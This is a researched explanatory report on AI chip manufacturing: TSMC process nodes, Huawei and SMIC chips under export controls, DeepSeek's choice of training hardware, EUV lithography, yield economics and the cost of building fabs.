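Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly equal to its capacitance (how much charge it moves per volt) times the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage saves 19% of the energy. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, and a better process lets them work at a lower voltage. Voltage once fell in step with transistor size, but Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, date the end of that to the mid-2000s. Each gain has been harder to achieve since then.

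TSMC publishes each node's gains over an earlier one. The table combines figures from *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* and a later report on N2, both from Tom's Hardware. A designer can take the extra speed, the lower power or some of each, but not both in full.

| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N7 to N5 | 15% higher | 30% lower | Not given |
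| N5 to N3E | 18% higher | 34% lower | 1.3 times |
| N3E to N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.15 times |

The density figures are for a whole chip, which TSMC assumes to be 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. SRAM and analog circuits have almost stopped shrinking, so density increases less for the whole chip than for its logic. For logic alone, TSMC says N3E has 1.6 times the density of N5.

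The power savings compound from one node to the next. If each step cuts power by the amount in the table, an N2 chip needs about a third of the energy of an N7 chip, and about half that of an N5 chip, to do the same work at the same speed. These savings apply only to the logic dies. If HBM uses 30% of a package's power, moving the logic from N5 to N3E cuts the package's total power by 24% instead of 34%.

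### Gains from design, precision and memory

Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, according to a figure that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia. The move from the 5nm family to the 3nm family accounts for only a factor of about 1.5, because it cuts the power needed for the same work by 34%. The remaining factor of 3.6 must come from other changes. Memory is an obvious source, because Rubin reads its HBM at 22 TB a second and Blackwell Ultra at 8 TB. Nvidia's comparison is for inference. For training, peak arithmetic speed matters more, and Rubin's is 2.6 times Blackwell Ultra's, at a higher power rating.

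Nvidia's earlier step, from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, shows how much design can raise performance with almost no improvement in the manufacturing process, since both chips belong to the 5nm family. Peak performance rose from about 2 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers to 13.5 petaFLOPS on 4-bit numbers. Using two large dies instead of one doubled it, and halving the precision doubled it again. The remaining factor of about 1.7 came from a better design and more power.

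A developer confined to an old node can train with lower precision where the model tolerates it and put more silicon in each package. But companies with access to new nodes do these things too, so they keep their advantage.

### The 90-day run on weaker chips

Suppose each chip still draws 2 kW but delivers a third of the output of the chips in the earlier 90-day example. By TSMC's figures, this threefold difference in energy per operation is about the gap between N7 and N2. The developer would need three times as many chips and three times as much power to finish in 90 days.

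The next table also estimates interruptions, using the rate of one per 47,000 GPU-hours that Meta recorded while training Muse Wonder. The estimates assume that failures are random and that each one sends the whole cluster back to its last checkpoint. They ignore the time spent saving checkpoints.

| | Original chips | Chips with a third of the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for 90 days, no time lost | 64,300 | 192,900 |
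| Power | 129 MW | 386 MW |
| Electricity over 90 days | 278 GWh | 833 GWh |
| Average time between interruptions | 44 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Goodput, saving every 10 minutes, 2-minute restart | 85% | 61% |
| Goodput, saving every 3 minutes, 1-minute restart | 95% | 84% |

At the 61% goodput in the first row, the larger cluster would take about 147 days. Adding chips would help only up to roughly 370,000, because each chip brings more failures, and beyond that point a larger cluster would make slower progress. With that recovery time, no number of the weaker chips would finish in 90 days. Faster recovery solves the problem, so the limit comes from engineering rather than from the node itself.

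A 3D torus has three links per chip, because each chip shares its six links with its neighbours, so the network would also grow from about 193,000 links to 579,000. Each added link is another part that can fail, and the total traffic for combining gradients also triples if each chip still holds the same share of the model.

The run costs less than three times as much on weaker chips because each chip is cheaper. Epoch AI assumes about $40,000 for a Blackwell Ultra and $20,000 for Huawei's best current chip. If chips at those prices last four years, the hardware for a 90-day run costs about $158 million with the stronger chips and $238 million with the weaker ones. Electricity, at an assumed $70 a megawatt-hour, adds $19 million and $58 million respectively. The total is about two-thirds higher with the weaker chips, before networking, buildings and lost time. A rich developer could pay that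 if someone could supply 192,900 chips.

### What SMIC can make without EUV

China provides the best real-world test of these costs. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, though it has revised the rules several times. Nvidia first responded with weaker versions for Chinese buyers, such as the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. Other controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from Chinese foundries. Huawei, the Chinese designer of the Ascend accelerators, was one of TSMC's largest customers until controls cut it off in late 2020.

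Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, is a third-generation 7nm process unrelated to TSMC's N3. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest wires with older equipment, in several steps for each layer. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Huawei phone processor and found that its wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, which takes quadruple patterning. The wires in TSMC's comparable N6 process repeat about every 40 nanometres, which takes only double patterning.

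SMIC still reached 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6 and about 224 million for its N3P. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places N+3 well behind the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. More patterning steps mean more masks, higher costs and more chances of misalignment, so SMIC may not match N6's price even at a similar density.

Energy efficiency is harder to judge. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of phone chips, one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. But part of that gap exists because Apple's core was built to save power and Huawei's was built for speed, and because Apple's designs are better. If N+3 were as efficient as TSMC's 7nm process, which is a generous assumption, it would use about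 2.2 times as much energy per operation as N3E.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach the density of TSMC's N5 without EUV. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to make chips denser than 5nm-class this decade. In September 2026, Chinese researchers showed working 3nm-class transistors made without EUV, but Shilov says a full production process is years away (*China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, 2026).

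### Huawei's chips and the memory limit

Huawei's current Ascend 950 comes in two versions that use the same compute die. The 950PR is for prefill. The 950DT has faster memory, so it suits decode and training better.

| Chip | Process | Peak at 4 bits | Memory | Memory speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC N+3 | 2 petaFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 | 2 petaFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
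| Blackwell Ultra | TSMC 4NP | 13.5 petaFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | TSMC N3P | 35 petaFLOPS | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 1 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 4 bits, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend. Transistor density explains little of that gap, because TSMC's 5nm family, used for Blackwell Ultra, is only about 1.2 times as dense as N+3, used for the Ascend. Blackwell Ultra also has 2.1 times as much compute silicon, with two dies of about 850 square millimetres against Huawei's two of about 400. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from design, clock speed and power, and the manufacturing process also affects clock speed and power.

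SMIC's process probably also explains the small dies, which Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose to improve the yield. The dies in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, were about 665 square millimetres, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. If a wafer had 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, about 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies. The smaller dies would therefore provide about 70% more working silicon per wafer.

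According to Epoch AI, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei built the 910C with HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. The Chinese supplier, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume, and the 950PR seems to use a slower kind of memory for that reason. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half will be 950PRs without normal HBM, 430,000 will be 910Cs that use up the Samsung and SK hynix HBM, and only about 320,000 will be 950DTs.

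In total, these chips have as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million. Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei had to depend entirely on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects its share to stay near 1% through 2028.

Some analysts think SMIC's factories are a tighter limit than memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design ability. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. But 1.5 million Ascends need only about 3 million compute dies, and SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it gave them all of its capacity. For Huawei, the memory estimate is therefore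 more convincing. Smaller Chinese designers without Huawei's claim on SMIC's capacity may well run out of wafers before memory, although SMIC is now licensing its two newest processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

Huawei can't meet demand for its Ascend chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling them widely abroad.

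### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks as one fast group, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. Huawei calls such a group a supernode. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

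The next version connects up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, four times as many as the previous generation (董 and 白, 2026, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*). At this size, copper cables can't carry signals far or fast enough, so Huawei converts the signals to light a few centimetres from the chip. With 4 petaFLOPS per chip at 4 bits, the supernode would peak at about 16 quintillion operations a second. A Google TPU 8t superpod reaches 121 quintillion with a little over twice as many chips.

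At Huawei's September conference, rotating chairman Wang Tao said that clusters of 100,000 chips were becoming standard for training the best models, but that communication between chips kept their useful output far below their combined capacity. Another executive said Huawei's new interconnect raises the share of peak speed that such a cluster achieves from 20% to 35%, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*. Epoch AI puts the usual range for pre-training at 15% to 35%, so Huawei is promising the top of that range.

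At 35% of its 8-bit peak, each Ascend 950DT sustains 0.35 petaFLOPS, so a Chinese developer would need about 367,000 of them for the run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is more than Huawei's estimated output of that version for all of 2026. At 20%, the run would need 643,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which is closer to what Anthropic says most of its frontier models used, would need 37,000 chips at 35% or 64,000 at 20%, a large but possible order for Huawei.

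The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, has twice the speed. At 35% of its 8-bit peak, it would sustain 0.7 petaFLOPS, almost exactly the same as the weaker chip in the table above. Huawei had originally planned the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, according to Fortune (2025), so the chip is ahead of schedule. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, when Huawei's first Ascends with stacked logic dies are due.

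### Which chips trained the Chinese models

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, had slower links and came with weaker software.

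Others have since used Ascend for part of the training process. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models, including one with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team described the work in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) and added reinforcement learning in November in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Because the team updated every parameter, the chips had to run the backward pass and the update step of a very large model. But the cluster was far smaller than pre-training needs, and DeepSeek had already pre-trained the models. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference and struggling with training.

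DeepSeek now reportedly plans to try again, training its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report, which is based on several industry sources, and adds that Ascend chips have so far been used mainly to run DeepSeek's models rather than train them. The table includes DeepSeek V3 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, whose developers published the hardware in their own technical papers.

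| Model | Work | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | Pre-training | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | Pre-training | About 6,000 Ascends |
| DeepSeek V4 | Pre-training | Probably Nvidia GPUs |
| DeepSeek V4 | Post-training by the Huawei-led team | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| DeepSeek V5 | Training, reportedly planned for 2027 | Ascend 950s |

Huawei pre-trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on its Ascend chips. This shows that the chips can be used to pre-train a large model, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei needs DeepSeek because it has no frontier laboratory of its own to prove its chips, while DeepSeek needs Huawei because it can't buy enough computing power.

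### Why DeepSeek fell back on Nvidia

The manufacturing node alone can't explain why DeepSeek found Huawei's Ascend chips good enough for inference but not for training in 2025, because older transistors make every operation cost more in both. DeepSeek didn't need a huge number of chips for training either. Even if an Ascend had only half the speed of an H100, about 4,100 of them would have matched the arithmetic speed of the cluster that trained V3, and Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025. A larger model would have needed more, but still a small part of that output.

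Memory supply isn't a much better explanation. Scarce HBM limits how many good chips Huawei can make, but decode depends on fast memory more than training does, so a shortage should have hurt inference first. Memory supply matters more for the future, since the 950DT is the version that needs HBM.

Training code is much harder to move to a new chip than inference code, and even inference on Ascend took a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular serving program, only partly matched the features available on Nvidia's chips.

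DeepSeek has done much to narrow this gap. At the end of September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its tools, including its kernel language and its libraries for matrix multiplication and for routing tokens to experts. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, its program for serving models on Ascend (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run Global Times). DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). Shan and Patel already call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027, while Epoch AI considers the software far less mature than CUDA. Shan and Patel looked closely at the code, but most of what they examined concerns inference, so their view is less persuasive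 for training.

Unreliable chips would also produce the 2025 pattern, because failures disrupt training far more than inference. The direct evidence is thin and comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Shan and Patel find signs of uneven manufacturing. Only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so it sells the chips in many versions and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. Such sorting is normal, and Nvidia also does it for its compute dies. But a training cluster with mixed versions would run at the speed of its slowest chips unless engineers divided the work unevenly.

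Software and reliability problems together therefore explain DeepSeek's return to Nvidia better than the node or the memory does. Engineers can fix both problems without a better factory. If they do so by 2027, the size of V5 will depend mainly on how many 950DTs DeepSeek can get and how much of their peak speed it can use. At 20% of peak, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need a fifth of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and at 35% it would need about a ninth.

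## Why is leading-edge manufacturing so hard to copy?

SMIC can't buy the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Intel, Samsung and the Japanese company Rapidus, founded in 2022, can, but none of them has caught up with TSMC. Besides buying the machines, a newcomer has to run more than a thousand processing steps almost without error and sell enough chips to pay for the factory while it learns.

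### How a factory patterns a wafer

A fab, or chip factory, builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wires above them. Most layers go through a similar cycle. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine shines light through a mask carrying that layer's pattern and projects a shrunken image of it onto the resist. A developing chemical washes away the exposed resist, and gases or acids then etch the film where the resist is gone. For some layers, a machine also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The fab polishes the wafer flat, inspects it and starts on the next layer, which has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

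Manufacturing on N3 takes well over 1,000 steps, according to *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, 2021). If each of 1,000 steps went right 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of dies would survive them all, compared with about 90% if each step went right 99.99% of the time.

The cycle is also slow. A fab takes one to two days per mask layer, according to estimates collected by the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, and the wafer spends most of that time waiting for busy machines. At a day and a half per layer, 80 layers take 120 days, or about 17 weeks, which is within the 14 to 20 weeks that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade body, estimated for advanced chips in 2021.

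An engineer who changes an early step may therefore wait months to find out whether the finished chips are better. If each round takes 17 weeks, only three consecutive rounds fit in a year. Fabs shorten the wait by rushing test wafers past the queue, and they try many changes in parallel, but a newcomer can't eliminate the wait by spending more.

### EUV and its only maker

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres that the best older machines use. No lamp produces EUV light, so the machines of the Dutch company ASML make it from droplets of molten tin, which a generator shoots through a vacuum at 70 metres a second, according to ASML. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that is about 40 times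 hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. The latest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. The light bounces about eleven times on its way to the wafer, and each mirror reflects at most 70% of it, according to Winston's *ASML* (2026). At most about 2% of the light reaches the wafer, so a weak source makes the machine too slow to be worth using. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, delivered 1 watt of EUV light. In 2018 the company reached 250 watts, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers could start volume production.

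ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, also worked on EUV but gave up. ASML expected the research to take six years, but it took 16 years and about $10 billion, according to The Executive Brief's *ASML ships EUV machines at $400 million each*. A company that wanted to copy the machine would also have to copy ASML's suppliers. About 80% of ASML's materials costs go to outside firms, including the German company Zeiss, which makes all of its optics. ASML warned in its annual report, quoted by longform.social, that without enough output from Zeiss it would be "materially unable to conduct its business".

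In 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the price of an EUV machine at $150 million. The standard model now costs more than $200 million. The newest kind, High-NA, costs about $400 million and gathers light from a wider angle, which lets it print finer details.

Without EUV, a fab has to print a fine pattern in several passes, as SMIC does. One exposure with 193-nanometre light can print wires that repeat about every 80 nanometres. To halve that spacing, the fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with another material and removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines in place of each one. Doing this twice is called quadruple patterning. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2017 that a 5nm chip made without EUV could need 100 mask layers, compared with 40 to 50 for a 28nm chip. TSMC instead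 used EUV for 14 layers of N5.

### Why large dies punish a newcomer

Dust, stray particles and tiny flaws in the patterns ruin some of the dies on every wafer. If these defects land at random, the share of dies with none at all is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of fatal defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none, given that average.

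The table compares an experienced foundry, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, with a newcomer that has 0.3, for two die sizes. A wafer has room for about 64 dies the size of a large AI accelerator, or 640 dies about the size of a phone processor. The costs assume $20,000 for a finished wafer, close to the N3 price that SemiAnalysis reported in 2021.

| Die | Defects per cm² | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafer cost per working die |
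| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 29 | $700 |
| 8 cm² | 0.3 | 9% | 6 | $3,400 |
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 579 | $35 |
| 1 cm² | 0.3 | 74% | 474 | $42 |

A newcomer making phone processors gets about 18% fewer working chips per wafer than the experienced foundry, so it could compete by charging about 18% less for each wafer. On accelerator dies it gets 80% fewer, so it would have to sell its wafers for about $4,000 each. The difference in defect density is the same in both cases, but accelerator dies are larger, and the share of working chips falls exponentially with die area multiplied by defect density.

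Real defects tend to cluster, which raises the yield of large dies because a second defect on the same die does no further harm. Murphy's formula, a common alternative that allows for clustering, puts the newcomer's yield at 14% instead of 9%.

Designers reduce the problem much more by switching off the faulty parts of a die and selling the rest. Suppose 60 identical cores take up 6 of the die's 8 square centimetres, circuits that every core needs take up the other 2, and the designer accepts any die with at least 56 good cores. The newcomer's yield then rises from 9% to about 53%, and the experienced foundry's from 45% to about 82%. The drawback is that about 5% of each die goes unused, even when every core works. Nvidia uses this method in its dies. The H100 die has 144 main processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on.

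A newcomer can make large dies, but its wafers would be worth only about 65% as much to a customer as an experienced foundry's, or $13,000 instead of $20,000.

All of this assumes that the process basically works and that the only defects are random. Rapidus has made working 2nm transistors with EUV machines, but it reportedly can't yet combine them into working SRAM memory cells, which puts its plan for mass production in 2027 at risk (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Each SRAM cell normally needs six closely matched transistors, packed as tightly as the process allows, and one of Google's TPU 8i chips has about 18 billion such transistors in its SRAM. A chipmaker can therefore make excellent transistors in the laboratory and still be years away from making an accelerator.

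### Learning by volume

Defect density falls as a fab gains experience, and a fab that makes more wafers gains it faster. Suppose an etching machine drifts and causes a fault on one wafer in every 500. A fab that makes 1,000 wafers a month gets two faulty wafers, which look like bad luck. A fab that makes 90,000 gets 180, and its engineers can trace them to the same machine. Making a variety of chip designs also helps, because each has different patterns and may expose a weakness that the others missed.

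TSMC names volume and variety as the main causes of faster improvement. *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (Tom's Hardware) describes the defect-density curves that TSMC published in April 2025 for its last four nodes. On all four, defects fell sharply around the start of mass production. N2 had a lower defect density than N3 at the same stage, even though it uses a new type of transistor, and more customers had submitted designs for it. *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (TechNode, 2026) reports TSMC's later statement that N2's yield is also improving faster than N3's did. TSMC probably chose flattering curves to publish, but N2 provided 8% of its wafer revenue within a year of entering mass production, so customers must be getting usable chips.

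Phone companies pay for much of the work of learning to reduce defects in a new process, which suits their dies because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. Defect density has dropped by the time accelerator designers adopt the process. A newcomer whose first customers want accelerators has to learn on large dies, which are the hardest to make without defects.

TSMC also gets more manufacturing practice than its rivals. Tom's Hardware, in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, expects TSMC's N2 capacity to reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Intel's newest fab, Fab 52, should reach about 40,000 at full capacity. AI chips have given TSMC more practice with large dies in particular. According to SemiWiki, TSMC expected to ship eleven times as many accelerator wafers in 2026 as in 2022, and six times as many dies larger than 5 square centimetres.

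A manufacturer with better yield attracts more customers, and making their wafers improves its yield further. But this advantage shrinks as a node matures, because the leader has fewer defects left to remove and a follower can still make large gains. The leader therefore stays ahead in yield only if it keeps starting new nodes first. Samsung now makes Nvidia's Groq 3 chips on a 4nm process, several years after TSMC introduced its own.

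### Paying for a fab

A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), and the company then has to raise the yield. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2021 that a fab needs ten EUV machines to make about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. Ten machines cost $1.5 billion at the time. ASML, which makes them, said in October 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand (Euronews, 2026, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*), so buyers may also have to wait.

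Suppose a fab costs $25 billion, can make 50,000 wafers a month and has to earn back its cost in five years. If it runs full, it makes 3 million wafers in that time, so each must cover about $8,300 of the construction and equipment cost. Materials, power and staff add $5,000, for a total of about $13,300 per wafer. If the fab runs half full, the total rises to about $21,700. At a price of $20,000 per wafer, the owner needs to fill about 56% of capacity to avoid a loss, before spending anything on research.

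The newcomer in the earlier example could charge only $13,000 per wafer because of its lower yield on accelerators. It would lose about $300 on each wafer even with a full fab. A company can accept that for a few years if it has other profits, government support or a very patient customer.

TSMC can pay for new fabs out of the income from its existing ones. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross margin was 66.4% and its operating margin 58.7%, on revenue of $46.7 billion, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's earnings call. It spent $13.8 billion on buildings and equipment that quarter, less than half of its operating cash flow. Older lines help, since the N5 and N7 families still provide 38% of wafer revenue, and TSMC is converting some N5 equipment to make N3 wafers.

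Research costs also favor large foundries. TSMC spent NT$246 billion (nearly $8 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 6.5% of its revenue (TSMC's annual report). A foundry with a tenth of TSMC's revenue would have to spend 65% of its revenue to match that budget.

A margin this high should attract competitors, and it gives customers a reason to help one get started. It also lets TSMC cut prices a lot if a competitor gets close. At a gross margin of 66%, a $20,000 wafer costs TSMC about $6,800 to make, roughly half what the newcomer in the example pays.

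Even TSMC finds it costly to copy its own fabs. It expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years, as more American fabs start up. That is a modest cost for a company with such high margins, which suggests that most of the know-how can move with TSMC's experienced people and established methods. A newcomer lacks both.

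Much of that know-how is secret. TSMC registered 656,387 trade secrets in its internal system between 2013 and 2025. A competitor couldn't get the same information from patents, which describe an invention without listing the thousands of machine settings that make it work reliably.

### Why customers find it hard to leave

A chip design works only on the manufacturing process it was drawn for. The foundry gives engineers a process design kit, a set of files that describe how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. Engineers also reuse ready-made circuit blocks, and each block has to be redrawn for every process and then tested in silicon.

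TSMC and its partners offer about 93,000 of these library items, 12% more than a year earlier, and about 4,000 design kits. Customers used them to make 12,682 different products in 2025. A company that moves to another foundry, even one whose wafers are just as good, may not find the blocks it needs, and it has to redo the physical layout, order new masks and check everything again. For an accelerator designer, this work could take up much of the chip's useful life.

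TSMC makes it easier for customers to stay with it. Its planned A13 process uses the same design rules as A14, the node before it, so customers can move to it at a lower design cost (TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*). A competitor can offer to pay for customers to move to its process or make its design rules resemble TSMC's, but it also needs many suppliers to prepare circuit blocks for that process, and those suppliers prefer the process with the most customers.

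### Packaging is a second skill

A foundry that matched TSMC's dies would still have to join them to HBM. CoWoS, TSMC's process for doing this, relies on thousands of tiny connections that must all line up. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package tends to bend, which can crack the connections.

Errors also cost more during packaging, because one failed attachment may waste all the good parts in a package, including scarce memory. A package with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks has ten parts to attach. About 90% of these packages work if each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, and about 99% work if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

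The packages keep getting bigger. TSMC measures them in reticles, the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 8.6 square centimetres. It has made 3.5-reticle packages since 2024. On the October call, chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC was now producing 5-reticle packages, which he thought no other company could do, and was developing 9- and 14-reticle versions.

Packaging is still easier to copy than the dies, because its wiring is far coarser and doesn't need EUV machines. Chiam and colleagues note that specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor have already taken on some CoWoS work, and that Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB, an Intel alternative that joins neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large base. New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* reports that a newer version of EMIB reached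 a yield of about 90% this year. The remaining failures would still be expensive if each one destroyed a full set of HBM.

### How Intel lost its lead

Companies and countries have lost this lead before. American firms had more than half of the world's semiconductor sales in the early 1980s, but Japan then overtook them with help from its industry ministry, according to *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips*, from CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. Japan later lost its lead too.

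Intel is the closer comparison, because it had many of the advantages that TSMC has now, including high margins, large volumes and the best process. It began selling chips with FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, in 2012, about three years before TSMC made them in volume. But its 10nm process, planned for 2016, didn't reach volume production until 2019. TSMC's comparable N7 arrived in 2018.

Intel had tried to do too much in one step. It wanted wires that repeated every 36 nanometres, which took quadruple patterning, and it changed several materials and structures at the same time. When many things change at once, engineers struggle to tell which one is ruining the dies, and each test takes months. TSMC's N7 wires repeated every 40 nanometres, so double patterning was enough. Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, switched the company to the smaller "half node" steps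 that TSMC uses. Intel later dropped 20A, one of the processes on his schedule, so SemiWiki's *Intel and TSMC do not Slow 3nm Expansion* was too optimistic when it credited the switch with fixing Intel's process problems.

Intel was also slow to adopt EUV. TSMC first used it in volume on a few layers in 2019 and on N5 in 2020, while Intel's first EUV process reached volume production in 2023. Phone companies had also come to rely on other manufacturers. Intel made chips almost entirely for itself, so when its PC and server chips were stuck on an old process, it had no outside customers whose designs it could learn from, as TSMC did with Apple and dozens of others.

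TSMC has had setbacks too. N3 started three to four months later than the usual schedule, and its first version, N3B, disappointed customers. TSMC kept those customers because no other foundry had a better process at the time. Intel's mistake lost it the lead because TSMC had a good process ready, room to grow and a library of designs that any customer could use.

TSMC could therefore lose its lead, but probably only if it makes a serious mistake while a competitor has a working alternative. One possible mistake is its decision to delay adopting High-NA EUV. Intel, Samsung and the memory maker SK hynix already have the machines, according to Tom's Hardware in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, while TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and the cost low enough. Intel made a similar delay with EUV, but the risk for TSMC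 is smaller because it can print finer patterns by patterning a layer twice with its existing EUV machines, and it has far more practice with them than Intel had with quadruple patterning.

The evidence on whether a competitor will be ready is mixed. Intel's finance chief says defects on its future 14A process are falling at a pace the company hasn't seen since its 22nm generation (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*). *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030* (Chang, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the process will arrive much later than investors hope. Both could be true, since defects can fall quickly from a high starting point and still be too common for a large die. Even a successful competitor would need years to build fabs and win over designers, so accelerator companies would probably know about the change well before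 they could move most of their orders.

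## How much can TSMC make, and who gets it?

Accelerator designers have to share what TSMC can make because no other foundry is ready to take most of their orders. TSMC publishes its spending and its revenue by node, but not its capacity for N3, N2 or CoWoS, so the capacity figures come from analysts and people in the supply chain.

In the third quarter of 2026, N3 made up 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and N2 made up 8%, according to 张. High-performance computing, the sales category that includes AI accelerators, made up 68% of revenue, and smartphones made up 21%. AI's share is lower than 68% because the category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. In July, TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), up from the $52 billion to $56 billion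 it had planned in January.

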